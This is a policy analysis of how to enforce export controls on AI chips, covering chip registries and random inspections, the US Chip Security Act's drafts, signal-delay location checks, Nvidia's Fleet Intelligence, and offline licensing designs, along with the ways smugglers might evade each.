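Suppose the registry lists 100,000 chips and 1% of them, or 1,000, are missing. Each random check has a 99% chance of finding the chip where it should be. The chance that 300 checks all find the chip in place is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 checks have about a 95% chance of revealing that at least one chip is missing.

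The number of checks needed is ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S), where p is the desired confidence, N the number of missing chips and S the number on the list. In this example, that is about 298. CNAS wanted 90% confidence of noticing if 10,000 out of a million chips were missing, which takes about 229 checks, or about 460 a year if repeated every six months.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are missing. If 1% are missing, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the list has 100,000 chips or 10 million. But if the list grows from 100,000 chips to a million and the number missing stays at 1,000, the share falls to 0.1%. Then 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. CNAS therefore expected BIS to need about 5,000 checks a year once 10 million controlled chips were abroad, at a cost of about $12 million.

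A missing chip doesn't prove smuggling, because the registry entry may be wrong. If clerical errors affect 0.5% of entries, 300 checks have a 78% chance of turning up at least one apparently missing chip even if none were smuggled. BIS would need to know the normal error rate before it could interpret the results.

The calculation also applies to the whole list rather than to any single owner. At one check per 2,000 chips a year, the shell company with 2,400 chips would average 1.2 checks a year and have a 30% chance of none in any given year. CNAS suggests inspecting risky buyers more often than trusted cloud companies, which would help if BIS can tell which buyers are risky.

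### How to cheat a registry

Posting chips to an office for inspection is cheap, but it gives a smuggler time to bring the right chip back. CNAS relies on a deadline too short for a chip to arrive from China or Russia unnoticed. That seems optimistic, because a chip fits in hand luggage and the flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Unannounced visits are much harder to cheat, especially if the inspector brings a list of chip numbers and asks to see those chips within the hour. Scher and Thiergart would also put cameras inside data centres and monitor the exits, which requires more access than most governments would now give foreign inspectors.

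BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes smugglers using non-working replica servers to pass inspections while the real chips go elsewhere. An inspector who reads the chips' IDs would catch a crude replica, but not one with a circuit that returns the expected IDs. Requiring each chip to answer a new challenge using a private key stored inside it would catch both.

False entries are harder to spot. Two companies under the same owner can both confirm a sale that never took place. A shell company can also register real chips and ship them out after the inspection, as the one in Malaysia could have done.

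Even so, if the shell company's 2,400 chips disappeared, the registry would show which distributor had sold them and who else had bought from it. A registry therefore seems most useful against distributors that repeatedly supply smugglers.

The biggest gap is the chips that companies sold before the registry began. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the world had a few million high-performance AI chips in 2024, and knew of no central record of them. A registrar could start with the makers' sales records and ask each buyer where the chips are now. Honest cloud companies would answer, but the owners of smuggled chips would not. Random checks would never find those chips because BIS would choose which chips to check from the registry, so the 95% in the example applies only to listed chips.

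This also means a company could hide unlisted chips among listed ones. If Fellgate added 3,000 smuggled chips to its 20,000, inspectors would still find every chip they picked from the registry. They would also have to pick chips in the hall and look them up in the registry.

AI chips stay useful long after their release. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated a developer who trains a model across many small sites to stay below a registration threshold. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, was often the best choice. In one simulation, 625 sites with 50 A100s each matched the computing used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at a hardware cost of about $441 million. A registry that exempts small sites or removes old chips early would let any developer who can afford the hardware avoid registration this way.

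### Trade secrets and a list worth stealing

Competitors would like to know how many chips a company has, because the count is a good guide to how large a model it can train. TSMC similarly worries about revealing its production volumes, so Cankaya would let it keep the size of each batch secret. Thieves could also use a full registry to find chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each. A recent change of owner could alert them to a shipment in transit, and a hostile military could use the locations as a target list.

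Publishing the registry would let journalists and competitors spot shell companies that officials had missed, but a public list of exact locations seems too great a security risk. The registrar could keep the entries secret and publish national totals, along with a daily fingerprint of the registry like the one Cankaya proposes for TSMC. The fingerprints would reveal whether a corrupt official had rewritten old entries, but they wouldn't stop a thief from copying the whole database.

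Convergence Analysis notes that a registry would not restrict anyone by itself but would make later limits easier to impose, such as a cap on how much computing power a company may have. The group lists this as an advantage, but some people will object to a registry for this reason, including companies that expect to reach the cap.

### Disclosure duties in the United States and Malaysia

No government is known to run a registry of AI chips by serial number. The US has long required exporters of certain high-performance computers to report after shipment, and CNAS wanted to model its registry on that requirement. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold for cloud companies' clusters. Ansari gives the threshold as 10^20 operations a second, or about 101,000 H100s, so Fellgate's 20,000 would have been far below it.

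Malaysia may be the first to go further. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The duty is not yet in force, and The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the government expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027 and that the duty will apply only to chips under US export controls. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects are already operating. The minister has not said whether data centres will have to give serial numbers or admit inspectors.

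The electricity figures will be of limited use without serial numbers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts. If the owner ships 1,000 of them to China, the draw falls to about 4.8 megawatts, but it could also fall because customers are using the chips less.

Operators may not be able to answer every question about their customers. According to The Jakarta Post, Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told a Malaysian newspaper that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Companies that rent out only space and power may not know who uses the chips. Tan wants the government to set up a secure, confidential reporting channel first.

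US AI chips have needed a permit to leave Malaysia since July 2025, but importers currently need no licence, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Customs officers can count the chips that leave with a permit, but they don't know how many arrived, so they cannot work out how many should still be in the country.

Johari admitted to Parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for a list of the importers so that his officials can enter them in a registry. BIS should soon be able to identify some of them from the sales reports and licence applications that its November rule requires, but these will not cover the chips that arrived before the rule took effect.

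## The Chip Security Act and checks on where chips are

A registry records where a chip should be, but someone still has to check that it is there. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some way of checking the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad. This could be a visit from an inspector or an automatic measurement, made over the internet, of how far away the chip is. At the start of December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law.

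### Smuggling estimates and prosecutions

Congress took up the bill because of smuggling, though nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. CNAS's figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 was the middle of a very wide range. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times finding that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $50,000 each, the price in the Malaysian shell-company case, that is about 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year if the pace held. Reporters can count only the deals they trace, so this does not contradict the higher CNAS figure. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* puts smuggled sales at $2.5 billion, or about 50,000 chips at the same price.

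*Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's CSET in September 2026, says chips are indisputably reaching China and other unauthorised countries, although the exact volume is unknown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but that position is no longer tenable.

According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Justice Department also indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 for allegedly sending chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars of chips. If that sum is right, one group handled more than the Financial Times traced for the whole trade in three months. These are still allegations, but they were timely for the bill's sponsors,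 who were already citing a House committee's finding that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to build its model.

### From a House bill to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) followed on 15 May, sponsored by Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties. In August, Huizenga's side drafted an amendment to attach the bill to that year's defence bill, but the amendment did not become law. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026.

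Sponsors like to attach measures to the annual defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for half a century. By November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. By then the Republican senator Pete Ricketts was also citing Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed as a reason to pass the Match Act, a separate bill on chipmaking equipment. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act in the final bill, according to people who spoke to the journalist Maggie Eastland.

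As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. The White House had not endorsed the Act as of November, and administrations often lobby for changes at this stage. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a different chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence package.

### How the versions differ

The requirements have changed a good deal since the original bill. The table compares that bill with two later texts from the U.S. House of Representatives. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) is a marked-up revision from July 2025, and *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is an amendment that Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June 2026. Eastland's sources say that the final negotiations changed little.

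| | May 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for Commerce to impose the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the check must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a country of concern |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Same | Commerce may require a report when a check cannot rule out diversion |
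| Practices that count | Any mechanism that verifies location | On-site audits, certification by US-headquartered companies, distance checks over the internet, others | Same, plus statements by other companies that Commerce considers reliable |
| Waiver | None | After a new foreign direct product rule, with 7 days' notice to Congress | On competitiveness and security grounds, with 30 days' notice |
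| Kill switches | No clause | Nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require them | Same |

The change in reporting seems the most important. The original bill required an exporter to report what it learned about a diverted chip. If a chip simply stopped responding, the exporter had not learned of any diversion and did not have to report it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the committee passed in March, which required Commerce to make companies report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. If a chip stopped responding without explanation, the company would have had to report it after a reasonable time for repairs. The June version changed "includes" to "may include", so Commerce could leave this requirement out.

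The list of accepted practices is also generous, since a supplier could meet the requirement through audits alone if Commerce agreed. Rehman, who has no legal training, notes that the audits only have to be "periodic", which could mean visits that the owner knows about in advance. The complaint is fair because announced visits are easy to cheat. Self-certification is stricter than it sounds, because a US cloud company must keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

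The June text of the bill lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies, so the government ultimately controls the choice of method, although the Heritage Foundation praises the bill for leaving that choice to companies. Commerce also decides on waivers. The Secretary must consult the State, Defense and Energy departments, but none of them has a veto, so this is not dual control.

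The Act's kill-switch clause bars anyone from reading the Act as an order to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). The clause does not stop Nvidia from building such a mechanism or remove any power that Commerce has under other laws. Supporters overstate the clause. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, for example, claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Still, the July draft deleted the original bill's instruction that Commerce study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips.

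All these versions allow Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, but none requires it. Such a record would amount to the registry that CNAS wanted. The drafters seem to have been unsure what they meant by it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), the draft from August 2025, contains a leftover query about what the record was.

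### Measuring distance by signal delay

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip because the satellite signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and an owner can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* instead proposes timing a message. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number to sign, as in any check of a chip's identity, and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

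Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to travel both ways, so each millisecond of round-trip delay corresponds to a distance of at most 100 km.

Say Fellgate has 500 H100s in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from a landmark server in Singapore. A signal from the server to a chip and back would take 3.1 ms over a perfectly straight cable. Real cables bend, and the routers and the chip's own signing add time, so the server gets its reply after 7 ms. The chip is therefore at most 700 km from Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 ms. It could still be in Penang, or in Palembang in Indonesia. If a second server, in Penang, gets a reply in 5 ms, the chip must also be within 500 km of Penang, which rules out Palembang.

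(Microwave links are faster than fibre, at nearly 300 km per ms. A cautious regulator would therefore allow 150 km for each millisecond of waiting, or 1,050 km from Singapore, which is still well short of Shenzhen.)

Network faults can only make a chip look farther away than it is. If a cable breaks and Fellgate's traffic goes through Hong Kong, the reply might take 60 ms. The chip could then be anywhere within 6,000 km, a circle that includes almost all of China, so the test is inconclusive. The server can repeat the test all day and keep the fastest reply, because one quick reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby. This helps with congestion but not with a permanent detour, so landmarks need to be near the data centres they check.

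The servers need to be especially close to chips near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 ms to show that a chip is not in China. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two nearby data centres. The method also cannot show who is using the chip, so it cannot help enforce BIS's November rule on remote access.

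A smuggler cannot make a chip seem closer to a landmark than it is, because the chip's replies cannot travel faster than light. Copying the chip's private key onto another chip in Malaysia would fool the check, as O'Gara and colleagues described, but this takes skill and equipment. It is much easier to keep the smuggled chip off the internet, so that it never answers a landmark.

A chip may stop responding to location checks because it has broken, not because it was smuggled. If 5% of chips fail each year, as CNAS estimated, almost 1,000 of every million exported chips would stop responding each week without any smuggling. Some secure data centres also have no internet connection. BIS would need a list of which chips should respond, and inspectors to visit the suspicious cases. CSET therefore recommends combining signal checks with physical inspections, and making one body responsible for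 knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

Cost does not look like a serious obstacle. Transformer reports IAPS's estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is close to the $12 million that CNAS expected BIS to spend on 5,000 mail-in checks a year, but the servers could check every connected chip every day. Inspections would cost extra.

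CSET wants an independent, BIS-certified company to run the servers, because a chip maker running them would be checking on its own customers. That company would be a single point of failure, since a corrupt employee could clear a smuggled chip by recording a false reply time. Requiring two landmarks run by separate operators to agree would make this harder.

### Industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

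Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, partly because chips end up inside servers in data centres that outsiders cannot easily see into. This would be a good objection to a law requiring every chip's exact position, but it has less force against the June version, which only requires checking whether a chip has gone to a prohibited country.

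The security objection deserves more weight, because the software that answers landmarks has to accept messages from outside, and a bug in it could expose every chip that runs it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. That comparison is strained, because a chip that signs a random number does not give anyone access to its owner's data.

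Mandatory location checks could also drive away foreign customers. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look like an instrument of US control. China's cyber regulator had already questioned Nvidia in 2025 about alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Buyers who dislike tracking could turn to Huawei, though its chips are less capable and it makes far fewer of them.

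The CAIS Action Fund replies that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are. This may not reassure foreign buyers much, because the Act also lets Commerce verify a chip's location in any manner it considers appropriate. A better argument is that buyers who accept checks might one day receive more chips with less paperwork. Under the June version, Commerce's report to Congress must include any recommendations it has for more flexible export rules for chips with these mechanisms, but Commerce doesn't have to recommend such changes or make them.

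### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

While the industry was arguing about feasibility, Nvidia built its own location software. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, began as an optional tool for data-centre operators. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes it as a program that customers install themselves and that sends data on temperature, power use and location to an online dashboard. Jacobs thought it would do little against smuggling, because a smuggler could decline to install it.

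On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, far fewer than the few million high-performance AI chips that Scher and Thiergart estimated for 2024. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say which chip models the requirement covers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia plans physical inspections but has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse.

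Voltgrid News reports that the tool relies on attestation, which Nvidia supports only on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The tool therefore excludes older chips such as the H100. Transformer describes a successful demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so the limit seems to come from Nvidia's product rather than the older chips. Attestation also proves only which chip sent a report. A chip has no built-in way to determine its location, so its location needs separate evidence, such as reply times.

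The announcement weakens the argument that location checks are infeasible, but it does not replace the Act. It covers cloud providers, not companies that buy chips for their own use, and Nvidia can change its terms of sale at any time. Nvidia also cannot use the software to turn off a chip found in China.

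## Chips that stop working without a valid licence

A smuggled AI chip would be worth much less if it stopped working after a week or two. Offline licensing is a proposal to achieve this by making chips run only while they have a valid cryptographic licence, with each licence covering a limited amount of use. To disable a chip, the authority stops issuing licences for it, and the chip halts when its current licence runs out. The authority doesn't have to find the chip or send it a command. The scheme is called "offline" because the chip can check a licence file without an internet connection, so an owner could carry the file into a disconnected data centre on a memory stick.

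Two reports from January 2024, one from CNAS and one from the US research institute RAND, proposed the idea. O'Gara and colleagues say any version needs three parts: the licences, a meter that measures how much work the chip has done, and a "throttling action" that slows or stops the chip when it has done all the work its licence allows. The researcher James Petrie has worked out two designs in detail, one a firmware update for chips like the H100 and the other requiring new circuits in future chips.

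### The firmware design

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, looks for the simplest version that a chip maker could release within a year. Each licence is a small file with four parts:

- the ID of the chip it is for, so that nobody can use it on another chip
- a licence number, which goes up with each new licence
- an allowance, measured in clock cycles
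- the regulator's digital signature on the other three

The paper's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, or ticks of the chip's internal clock. At an assumed speed of 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz), the licence lasts about 6.8 days. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and the aim is only to switch chips on or off. A cycle count therefore doesn't show whether a chip is training a large model or running a hospital's software. O'Gara and colleagues list more specific things to count, such as multiplications or data sent between chips, which might let a regulator limit training without limiting some other work.

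Suppose that one of Fellgate's H100s has already used licence 40, and Fellgate has loaded licence 41.

1. The chip starts up and checks that Nvidia signed its firmware. If the signature is wrong, the chip doesn't start.
2. The firmware looks for a licence in the chip's memory. The file must name this chip, have a number above 40 and grant a sensible allowance (not a negative one, for instance). Its signature must match the regulator's public key, which Nvidia has included in the firmware.
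3. If the firmware finds no such licence, the chip asks for one and does no computing until it gets it.
4. If the licence is good, the chip records that it has used number 41, then adds 10^15 cycles to its meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

In step 4, the chip records the licence number before it tops up its meter. If it topped up first, an owner who managed to block the recording could run the chip on number 41 for a week, restart it and use the same file again.

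Honest owners also lose licensed time when the power goes off, because the chip loses its meter reading. If Fellgate restarts a chip after two days, it loses the remaining 4.8 days and has to load number 42.

Most of the paperwork could be automated. For offline chips, Fellgate could email the regulator a list of chip IDs. Petrie wants a regulator to decide who gets licences, since a chip maker might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. Nvidia could still distribute the licence files from its existing servers. Scher and Thiergart add that the regulator could renew licences only for chips that report their location or activity. This would make location checks much stronger, because a chip that stopped responding to the landmark servers would get no new licences and would halt within days, even if no inspector looked for it.

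### Old firmware, used licences and hoarding

Only the new firmware checks for a licence. Nvidia also signed the older versions, and those signatures are still valid, so without a further safeguard Fellgate could avoid licensing by reinstalling last year's version. Petrie relies on rollback protection, a counter in the chip that can only go up. If licensing arrives in version 12, Fellgate installs it and sets the counter to 12, after which the chip rejects version 11. An owner might skip that step, so the regulator should ask for an attestation that the counter has gone up.

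Rollback protection doesn't stop owners from continuing to run a flawed release. Suppose version 12 has a bug that lets owners skip the licence check. Nvidia can correct it in version 13, but a chip with its counter at 12 can keep running version 12 indefinitely. Refusing to license chips that have not moved to version 13 would not stop an owner who is using the bug, because that owner no longer needs a licence.

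Recording which licences have been used creates a similar problem. If the chip keeps this record in ordinary flash memory, Fellgate can copy the memory when licence 40 is the last one recorded, use licence 41, then restore the copy and use 41 again. Petrie would rather record each licence by blowing a tiny fuse, as factories do for chip IDs, because this is hard to undo. But an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. With 100 fuses and one used per licence, each licence must last at least 18 days for the chip to work for five years, and longer if the owner restarts it often. A thief could then use the chip for up to 18 days instead of 6.8.

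Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and send it to the regulator to be signed. This needs no record of old licences, but the chip can't start until the signed number arrives.

Owners could also hoard licences. The example licence has no expiry date, so its 10^15 cycles can be used at any time. If the regulator gave Fellgate a year's supply in advance, numbered 41 to 94, Fellgate could load them one after another and run its chips for a year without further approval. It could also collect new licences every week for chips that it had switched off, and save them for later. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue a new licence only after the chip attests that it has used up the previous one.

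Hoarding some licences is useful, though. If Fellgate's 20,000 chips run on weekly licences that renew on different days, and it has no spares, about 2,900 chips will stop each day that a breakdown keeps the regulator from issuing new ones. One spare licence per chip would keep them all running for another week while the regulator makes repairs, but it would also let a thief use stolen chips for an extra week.

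Nvidia's signing key is at least as sensitive as the regulator's. Petrie suggests dual control for licences, with several regulators signing each one. But the regulators' public keys are in the firmware, and anyone who can sign firmware can replace those keys or remove the licence check. A bribed Nvidia employee who can sign firmware could therefore defeat the system without any regulator's help.

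Petrie accepts that the firmware design would not stop every physical attack. For example, an owner might tamper with the wires that carry the meter's signals. Petrie hopes that such attacks would need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

### Thousands of separate locks

In the firmware design, one program decides whether the chip runs, so an attacker only has to defeat that program. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block checks its own licences and controls a minor but essential job, such as sending packets of data left or right. If its allowance runs out, the block stops doing that job and the chip produces wrong results.

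Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a random number, the challenge, which the chip passes to its owner, who sends it to the licensing authority. The authority signs the challenge, and the signed reply is the licence. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds to its allowance, which then falls with every operation the block performs. The block needs only the authority's public key, which the factory builds into the circuit, so it has no secret for an attacker to extract.

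The challenge has to be different every time, or the owner could reuse old replies. If challenges had three digits, there would be only 1,000 of them, and an owner who had saved replies to 500 could restart the block until one of those came up, which would take two tries on average. Petrie uses 128-bit challenges, of which there are about 3.4 × 10^38. The weak point is then the random number generator, because an attacker who could bias it towards certain numbers would make repeats more likely. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness.

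The blocks take up little room. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The harder engineering job is probably fitting them into a crowded chip without slowing it down.

The number of blocks matters because an attacker has to disable them without breaking the chip. Suppose an attempt on a single block succeeds 99.9% of the time. If all the blocks must be disabled, the attack works on about 37% of chips with 1,000 blocks (0.999^1,000) and about one in 22,000 chips with 10,000 blocks. The attacker's odds improve if the chip can tolerate a few dead blocks, and Petrie says at one point that disabling a majority would be enough.

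This calculation also assumes that each block fails independently. A design flaw in the signature circuit would be in every copy, so one trick might get past all 10,000 blocks. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some whose signatures a quantum computer could not forge.

One kind of block uses no cryptography. Before the chip leaves a trusted facility, staff store 10,000 secret bits in the block and give the authority a copy. Each challenge specifies 50 of those bits, and the licence consists of their correct values. After 100 licences, an owner who has kept them all knows at most half the secret, and so typically knows about 25 of the 50 bits in the next challenge. Guessing the other 25 could take 2^25 tries, or about a year at one try a second. That seems to overstate the protection, because an owner who requests a fresh challenge before each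 guess will sometimes get one with mostly known bits. This lowers the average to about 1.8 million tries ((4/3)^50), which would take about six weeks with the one-second delays that Petrie proposes for both the challenge and the check. An owner might also be able to attack many blocks at once.

Petrie wants the system to withstand a secret private project that has a billion dollars and is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Such a project might try to edit the circuits with a focused ion beam, but the most common of these tools are too coarse for the features of a modern AI chip, and each chip would need thousands of edits. A government is a more dangerous opponent, especially if it can get a hidden bypass into the design or the factory. To guard against this, Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to check that they match it.

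### Two billion signatures a day

Someone has to sign a licence in response to each of those challenges. In a footnote, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. That makes 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Under the firmware design, with one 6.8-day licence per chip, the same number of chips would need fewer than two signatures a second.

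Over five years the authority would issue 3.65 × 10^12 licences (1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 365 × 5). Petrie gives 36 × 10^12, which appears to be ten times too high. The footnote uses this total to find the chance that a new challenge matches an old one, and the correction lowers that chance from about 1 in 10^25 to about 1 in 10^26. Petrie's conclusion that repeats are not a worry still holds, because even an owner who tried a billion new challenges a second for a century would have about a 1 in 30 million chance of a match.

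Computers can produce 23,000 signatures a second, which is too many for officials to review. People would decide which chips belong on the approved list, and a machine with access to the signing key would sign licences for those chips. A corrupt official could then get 10,000 smuggled chips licensed by adding them to the list, without stealing the key, so dual control has to cover changes to the list as well as use of the key.

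The authority could reduce its signing load with a Merkle tree, the structure that Cankaya proposes for TSMC's production records. It would sign one root for all 1,000 challenges from a chip, reducing the total to about 23 signatures a second. Each block would then need to compute about ten extra digests to check that its own challenge was in the tree. Petrie's design does not include this, and the extra circuitry might not be worthwhile if signing takes little compute.

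Power cuts look like a bigger difficulty. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not stop the chips, but a block's allowance resets to zero whenever the power goes off. After a power cut at Fellgate, 20,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would need 20 million new licences before the site could work normally. Signing them at 23,000 a second would take about 14 minutes. If a storm had also cut Fellgate's internet connection, the chips would stay off until someone got the challenges out another way. Petrie suggests satellite links or carrying storage devices by hand. The firmware design handles power cuts better, because a spare licence stays in the chip's memory and works after a restart.

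Licensing also poses a security risk for disconnected data centres. Each round sends about 10 kilobytes of random-looking numbers out of every chip, and a security officer can't easily tell whether someone has hidden stolen data among them.

Losing the signing key would be worse than any of this. If an attacker destroyed every copy, all the chips would stop working for good once their licences ran out, because the matching public key is built into the silicon and can't be changed. For the same reason, an attacker who stole a copy could keep unlocking chips indefinitely. Petrie recommends backups in several places, joint control by several parties and separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would unlock only some of them. In the firmware design, Nvidia could replace a stolen key with an update.

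### What exists on today's chips

Nvidia's documentation for the H100 describes rollback protection as well as the firmware check at start-up. Petrie infers from this that the H100 has the essential features for firmware licensing, though it isn't clear how much protected memory is free for recording used licences. Ansari notes that the H100 also has counters for its operations, data transfers and power use. Engineers designed them for finding faults, and an owner can reach them through the firmware, so they would be an unreliable way to measure use by someone determined to cheat.

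The licensing mechanism itself has not yet been built. In April 2026, Ansari rated off-switches in AI hardware as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Petrie had estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. The estimate was explicitly a rough guess, made without access to Nvidia's designs, and covered only the engineering. A hardware version would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the new chips were in use.

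Intel already sells a similar system, Intel On Demand, in which customers pay for a licence that unlocks extra functions in a processor they already own. This shows that a chip maker can run such a system commercially, but not that the system would resist a smuggler with a laboratory. In RAND's version of offline licensing, an unlicensed chip would also keep working, but at 1% of its normal performance. Fellgate's 20,000 chips would then do the work of about 200, which might be enough for an orderly shutdown.

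The closest thing to a working example runs on a small embedded chip. El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, put a gate between a processor and an accelerator, the circuit that does the arithmetic for a small language model. A separate authority approves each job by encrypting its full list of instructions together with a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job, marks the number as used and only then passes the instructions to the accelerator. In tests, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that had been altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

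El-Hadedy's gate gives finer control than Petrie's security blocks, since the authority approves particular jobs rather than just an amount of use. Petrie mentions a similar control as a possible extension of the blocks, with licences that work only for specified model weights. But El-Hadedy's gate protects against faulty or hostile software, and the paper leaves physical attacks out of its scope. The gate also holds a secret key, and a reset wipes both the key and the record of used jobs. An owner who controls the reset and can load a new key could approve any job, so the result is little evidence of how well the gate would work on a smuggled chip.

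Chips already sold are a problem for either design, because the blocks would have to be in the silicon from the start and the firmware works only if somebody installs it. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to update, or that BIS could make the update a condition of easier approval for later purchases. Fellgate would probably comply because it will want more chips, but a smuggler who already has 2,400 H100s in Shenzhen would keep the old firmware.

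### China's questions and Nvidia's refusal

An authority that can withhold licences from smugglers can also withhold them from any other chip owner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an advantage and includes offline licensing among the tools for a "Compute Pause Button", which would let governments halt the training of dangerously powerful models. If the licences only count clock cycles, though, the button would also stop chips that are doing harmless work. Foreign buyers would also see it as a kill switch controlled by another government.

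On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker version of the H100 designed to comply with US export rules. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator relied on three Chinese laws covering cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and asked for supporting documents.

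The regulator also pointed to US lawmakers' calls for tracking. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a US lawmaker's proposal from that period that would have restricted chips' ability to start up, which is close to offline licensing. So the suspicion had some basis in US proposals, if not in Nvidia's products.

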